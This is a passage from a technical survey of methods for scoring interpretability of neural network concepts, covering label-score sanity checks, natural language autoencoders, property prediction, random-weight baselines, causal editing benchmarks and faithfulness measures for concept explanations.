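Bricken and colleagues also tested their descriptions against the words that each latent makes more likely to come next. Using only the description, Claude judged whether a word was a plausible continuation. Half the words were ones the latent promoted and half were random, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons. This tests a property of the latent other than its activations, but not a property of the inputs that activate it.

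### Two sanity checks for label scores

Researchers have used many formulas to compare descriptions with activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 of them into one framework and tested whether each could distinguish a correct description from one that was too broad or too narrow. Their first example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets.

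| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, and only IoU ranks it above all three.

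The two checks generalise this example. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit a good description, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labelled inputs doubles, as if the description were too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on neurons and probes from image and language models, and on idealised neurons that match a concept exactly. A metric passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in every version of both checks. The table gives the results on real units for 11 of the metrics.

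| Metric | Score drops with missing labels | Score drops with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| ROC-AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
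| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |

AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. Only these five metrics passed. Of the other 13, two gave inconclusive results and 11 failed.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a description that fits those inputs and an equal number of others is still correct for 99.99 per cent of all inputs, so its accuracy is almost the same as a perfect description's. Its F1 is 0.67 instead of 1, because F1 ignores the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description.

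Much of the older manual work has the same problem with recall. Raters who see only the inputs that activate a unit most, and say whether a description fits them, are measuring recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of crowdsourced studies, which it also describes as noisy and costly. It proposes using a model to choose the most informative inputs for people to rate, including some that activate the unit weakly or not at all.

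"Top-and-random" in the table means that half the test inputs are those that activate the unit most and half are random, as in the study by Bills and colleagues. This sampling explains why simulation scoring is biased towards recall. For the "stop" latent, the top texts all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and the random texts seldom contain "stop". The sample therefore includes almost no text on which the description "the word 'stop'" would make a wrong prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) got poor results when it audited the GPT-4 descriptions, with a precision of only 0.64 even for the 0.6 per cent of neurons with the best-rated descriptions.

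Oikarinen and colleagues also classify the scores of Bricken and colleagues as top-and-random. That seems a little harsh, because a third of Bricken and colleagues' test examples showed the tokens that most activate the latent in other contexts, where an overly broad description leads to wrong predictions. The top-and-random version that failed the check had no such examples.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose role they already knew, such as the output neuron for a particular class of image. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Ordinary correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, recall at 0.67, and top-and-random correlation at 0.66. Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it is very sensitive to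 a unit's average activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

Simulation and detection both need a latent or neuron to describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe single activations instead. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

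‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's code.

Both models start as copies of the network under study. At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation as input, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an R² of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learnt to rebuild activations from those descriptions. R² rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

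This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced R² only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Reconstruction, measured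 by R², improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

These checks apply to claims about the text, but claims about what the network is computing are harder to judge. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but no one can rule out that the network was representing dogs at that point.

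The best evidence for claims in descriptions of a model's activations comes from outside the activations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers looked for a cause and found training examples that paired translated English questions with answers still in the original language. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and used the difference to try to alter the model's plan for a rhyme, which worked about half the time.

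A natural language autoencoder doesn't sort inputs into concepts, so category utility doesn't apply to it directly. A tester would first have to group the inputs by what their descriptions mention, for example every activation whose description refers to Russian, and then score that group on other properties.

### Telling real groups from decoys

A judge model can also assess a group without any description. The 2026 experiment that clustered activations from Qwen with repeated k-means used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for this. In each trial, the judge received two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. The real set contained the top 20 snippets from one cluster, and the decoy set contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to identify the real set, so guessing would be right half the time.

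The judge chose correctly in about 97 per cent of trials for clusters and about 79 per cent for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. With 500 trials for each, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Even the coarsest level of the tree, with only 64 clusters, scored close to 100 per cent. The autoencoder had 65,536 latents, so one might have expected its groups to be narrower and more uniform.

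However, the author concedes that the comparison favoured the clusters. The experiment ranked each cluster's snippets by closeness to the centre and each latent's by strength of activation, and kept the top 20 of each. At the 64-cluster level, a cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so its top 20 were the closest 0.01 per cent. A latent had only about 39 candidates on average, so its top 20 were about half of the snippets that activated it, including many weak activations. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, and in ratings by Bricken and colleagues they also fitted a latent's interpretation less well than strong ones did.

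Smaller clusters reduce this advantage but don't remove it. With 2,048 clusters, each would have about 5,000 candidates, and the top 20 would still be the best 0.4 per cent. A fairer test would draw 20 snippets at random from each cluster and each latent. It would still give high scores to groups that are merely easy to recognise, such as the Qwen clusters that contain only the word "in".

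## What labels and property prediction each miss

A group that is easy to recognise may not help predict anything else. A group can also be informative about many properties even though nobody can describe it in a short phrase. Labelling and property prediction therefore miss different things, and neither can show whether the network uses a concept.

### Questions, costs and errors

| | Labelling | Property prediction |
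|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a short description fit the inputs that activate the concept? | Does knowing that a new input falls under the concept help predict facts about it? |
| Human input | People name and rate each concept, or set up a language model to do it | People choose the properties and find or make labels for the inputs |
| Cost per concept | High for people, roughly 12 cents to $1 for a language model that simulates activations | Close to nothing once the inputs have labels |
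| Typical error | A description that fits the strongest examples but not the rest | A low score for a good concept whose properties are missing from the list |

The figure of $1 per concept comes from Li and colleagues, who scored 200 concepts with GPT-4 in 2024. Prices have probably fallen since, but at that rate scoring a dictionary of 16,384 latents would cost about $16,000, and a second dictionary would cost as much again. Property labels describe the inputs rather than the concepts, so a tester can reuse them for every dictionary and network. The initial labelling can still be expensive, especially for properties that only an expert can judge.

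Labelling also uses less evidence per concept. Li and colleagues put the usual limit at about 20 examples for a human rater and 100 for a language model, whereas a property test can use every labelled input. Their three human raters agreed fairly well on a five-point scale, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.79. The language model's scores were less repeatable, and the correlation between two runs on the same concepts was below the usual minimum of 0.9.

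The typical labelling error appeared early, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which reports significantly lower label scores on random text fragments than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones. The latents still beat the baselines on random fragments, so the error affected the size of the scores more than the conclusion.

### Easy to name, poor at predicting

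In the Matryoshka hierarchy with nested sparsity for CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a top-level latent with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, the last of which splits into two. They think CLIP, which learnt from images paired with captions, places these images close together because English uses the word "pool" for both the water and the game.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images show water, and that a latent is active on 50 images: 20 swimming pools, 10 ponds and 20 billiard tables. The description "pool" fits most of these 50 images, so a judge model would probably give it a high score. But someone who knows only that an image falls under "pool" can't tell whether it shows water or a billiard table. Water appears in 60 per cent of the images where the latent is active and 18 per cent of the rest, which gives a two-sided gain of 0.017. A latent active on 50 images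 that all show water would have a gain of 0.067, four times as much.

These numbers are invented. Grandien and colleagues measured co-activation and image similarity, so the real latent's property rates are unknown. Its children would probably score well, since an image that shows a swimming pool also shows water. The parent could also be useful to someone building an image search engine, because it should help predict whether a caption contains the word "pool".

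### Good prediction without a short name

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) clustered the activations of seven language models with the method Dalvi and colleagues had used on BERT. It compared the clusters with many human categories, including word endings, capital letters, parts of speech, types of phrase and the groups in two dictionaries that sort words by meaning. A cluster again counted as a match only if 90 per cent of its words belonged to the category.

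The share of clusters that matched nothing on the list ranged from 27.6 per cent in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to 56.4 per cent in XLNet. Sajjad and colleagues call many of these clusters multi-faceted. One mixes the names of countries and other political regions with the related adjectives. Another contains past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. In BERT, 13 per cent of clusters matched a single part of speech, and another 25 per cent matched a combination of two or three.

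Sajjad and colleagues measured the overlap between clusters and categories, but not how well the clusters predict properties. A cluster can fail the 90 per cent rule and still be very informative. Suppose that 2 per cent of all tokens are country names, 2 per cent are nationality adjectives, and a cluster is half one and half the other. Neither category comes near 90 per cent of the cluster, but knowing that a new token belongs to the cluster raises the probability of its true category from 2 per cent to 50 per cent, a gain of 4.6 bits.

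It is not known whether the real multi-faceted clusters would do this well. The data used to form them contained up to ten occurrences of each word, so a fair test would have to use words that were not in that data.

### Is a property list just another set of labels?

A critic could say that property prediction doesn't avoid human labelling. People still decide which categories matter, but they write them down before looking at the concepts instead of afterwards. A concept that nobody thought to test for scores zero. For instance, the latent for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations would score close to zero on almost any general list.

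Results from Sajjad and colleagues support this objection. When they merged fine distinctions in their list, such as separate tags for different verb forms, the share of matching clusters in one version of BERT rose from 50.4 to 63.6 per cent. The clusters were the same, so the whole increase came from changing the list.

Scoring clustering and a sparse autoencoder against the same 500 properties can give a fair comparison even if the list is incomplete, but only if the omissions affect both methods equally. In the study by Sajjad and colleagues, the two multilingual models matched the list best, partly because they cut words into many small pieces and the list included word pieces and endings. XLNet matched it least, although it outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks. A shared list can therefore favour one network for reasons unrelated to the quality of its concepts, and it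 could favour one discovery method in the same way.

The tester can also take properties from records or from the network's own later output. A zoological database was written without any latent in mind, so nobody could have adjusted its entries to fit one. But people chose what to record, and a database of animals doesn't cover Supreme Court citations. Using the network's output removes human categories almost completely. It also captures a concept's effect on what the model produces, which ordinary labels neglect. Li and colleagues asked people to rate the coherence of the words that activated each concept and, separately, of the words that the concept made the model more likely to produce. The language model's label scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the first rating and only 0.09 with the second. The drawback, again, is that the network can be wrong about the inputs.

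Someone can always write a description to fit one group of examples, but a group that predicts diet, habitat and anatomy on new animals has probably picked out something real. Predicting many properties can still be weak evidence if those properties always occur together, so the tester has to group them first. It can also be weak evidence if the latent is active on only a single word, which a test on new words would expose.

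These replies make a high score more convincing, but a low score remains weak evidence against a concept, because the list of properties might not include what the concept is about. Labelling has the advantage here, since a person or language model that looks at the examples can come up with a category that wasn't on any list, as Dalvi and colleagues' annotators did with American rock musicians.

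### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores depend on anything the network has learnt. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of these models with random weights. In one version they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input) and randomised the rest. As a control, they ran the trained network with a new random embedding every time a token occurred.

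For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate that latent. In the largest model, the score curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

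A random network can produce latents that people understand because text is already sparse. Any particular word or topic is absent from most sentences. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero strengths, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so we can still use an autoencoder to look for it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the activations even sparser in small simulations by Heap and colleagues. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect explains their results.

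The trained and random networks' latents differed in a way that the label scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues took each latent's strongest examples, calculated each token's share of the total activation, and used the entropy of those shares to measure how widely the activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is zero if a latent is active on only one token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise. The random networks' latents therefore mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them very easy to describe.

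They would also do quite well on a careless property test. A latent for the token "sparrow" in a random network predicts feathers, flight and egg-laying on new texts, because these are facts about the word, and the word is still recognisable after passing through the random weights. That score would be correct, but it would reflect information already in the input. Category utility offers some protection, since it gives little weight to rare concepts. If 15 per cent of tokens are verbs, a latent active on one token in 10,000, always a verb, has a two-sided gain of about 0.00014, compared with 0.059 for a latent active on 5 per cent of tokens, nine-tenths of them verbs.

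Testing on new words would separate the networks more clearly. If all the weights are random, "sparrow" and "robin" enter the network as unrelated lists of numbers, so a latent that responds to one is no more likely to respond to the other than to an unrelated word. If the trained embeddings remain, the two words may already be similar, and a latent could extend to new bird names even though every later layer is random. The tester should therefore compute the same property scores for both random versions. The difference in scores between the trained network and the random version that keeps its embeddings measures what the trained later layers add. This difference should be larger for properties that depend on context, such as whether "record" is a noun or a verb, than for properties of the word alone. The random score for context-dependent properties may not be zero, because random layers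 mix in some information from neighbouring words.

Heap and colleagues did not score outside properties, so these are predictions. The closest evidence is the chess test, where coverage was much lower for an untrained network than for a trained one. Heap and colleagues doubt that board games are a good guide to results on text. Rare words tend to go with particular meanings, but a useful idea in chess need not be rare, so the gap between trained and untrained networks could be smaller for text.

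### Predicting a property and using it

A latent can predict a property perfectly even if the rest of the network doesn't use that latent. Suppose a layer computes two numbers for each of the eight animals from the earlier example. The first is 1 if the animal flies, and the second is 1 if it has feathers. The next layer uses only the first number to determine whether the network writes "takes off". A latent for the second number predicts flight correctly for every animal except the penguin, but changing that number never affects what the network writes.

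To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and watch the output. Li and colleagues do this by ablation, which removes a concept's direction v from an activation h:

h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v

Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, as in the experiments that amplified the neurons for weekdays. Patching copies part of the activation from one input into the processing of another. Patching has the advantage of using values the network produced, whereas strong steering can push an activation far outside its normal range, where a change in the output may not reveal much about normal processing.

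Li and colleagues compared such causal measures with measures of coherence among the words associated with each concept. For concepts from a small Pythia model, the rank correlations were only between 0 and 0.3, so how easy a concept is to read is not a reliable guide to how much it matters to the output. The coherence measures only approximate human judgement, which may lower the correlations somewhat.

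*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing the others. To edit the sentence "Paris is in France" with a sparse autoencoder, the tester encodes the token "Paris", replaces some of its latent values with those from "Tokyo", and converts the result back into an activation. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The tester uses examples to learn which latents to swap. The score is the average of cause (whether the intended fact changed) and isolation (whether the other facts stayed the same).

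Unlike property prediction, this shows that changing the latents changes the model's answers, and it penalises latents that mix the country with the language. The original tests compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of Distributed Alignment Search did best. That method uses labelled examples to find the part of the activation that controls each fact, which gives it an advantage over unsupervised concepts.

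A causal score also needs a baseline. An edit that changes nothing would get 0 for cause and about 1 for isolation, for an average of about 0.5. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports causal scores of 0.57 to 0.62 for partly random autoencoders whose decoder directions were entirely random, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained ones. The random result is only about 0.07 to 0.12 above the baseline, so it is much weaker than it looks, although the paper calls it surprisingly good.

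A third version, which kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, is harder to dismiss. It reached 0.78, slightly above full training, and its average label score was 0.88 compared with 0.90. The limit still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the encoder had no such limit. The result shows that good causal scores don't require the particular directions that normal training finds, but not that random concepts would do as well. The learnt choice of latents matters too, because a group chosen from tens of thousands can work well together even if no single latent represents "country".

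### How faithful are concept-based explanations?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes. Researchers often test this in image classifiers by deleting the most important concepts and measuring how far accuracy falls. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests are unreliable. It is often unclear how to remove a concept completely without affecting others, and the altered activation may be unlike anything the network normally produces. The second problem also applies to ablation and steering in language models.

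They propose to rebuild the classifier's output from the explanation alone. For each class i, the rebuilt score is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ sᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the image and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for the class. If the explanation is faithful, the rebuilt scores should match the network's own. Kumar and Ahuja convert both sets of scores into probabilities and calculate

distance = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

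This is the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes.

The first test of the measure used explanations whose quality was known. A perfect explanation scored 0. The distance rose to about 0.86 when the importances were random, and to about 0.88 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure did not use the importances, so it still gave a perfect score when they were random.

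Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven unsupervised methods on a classifier for 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a distance of 0.195, meaning about a fifth of the probability was misplaced. The worst method scored 0.932. An older method based on matrix factorisation chose the same class as the network for 98.9 per cent of images but had a distance of 0.628, so checking only the top answer would have hidden most of its errors.

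Five concepts per class is a strict limit, and two of the methods improved steadily when they could use more. The measure also works only at the final layer, where the classifier adds up weighted numbers, so it can't yet test the middle layers from which most sparse autoencoders take their activations. A concept can also score perfectly without being meaningful. The perfect explanation in the first check consisted of the classifier's own final weights, which reproduce its output exactly whether or not anyone can name them or use them to predict anything about an image.
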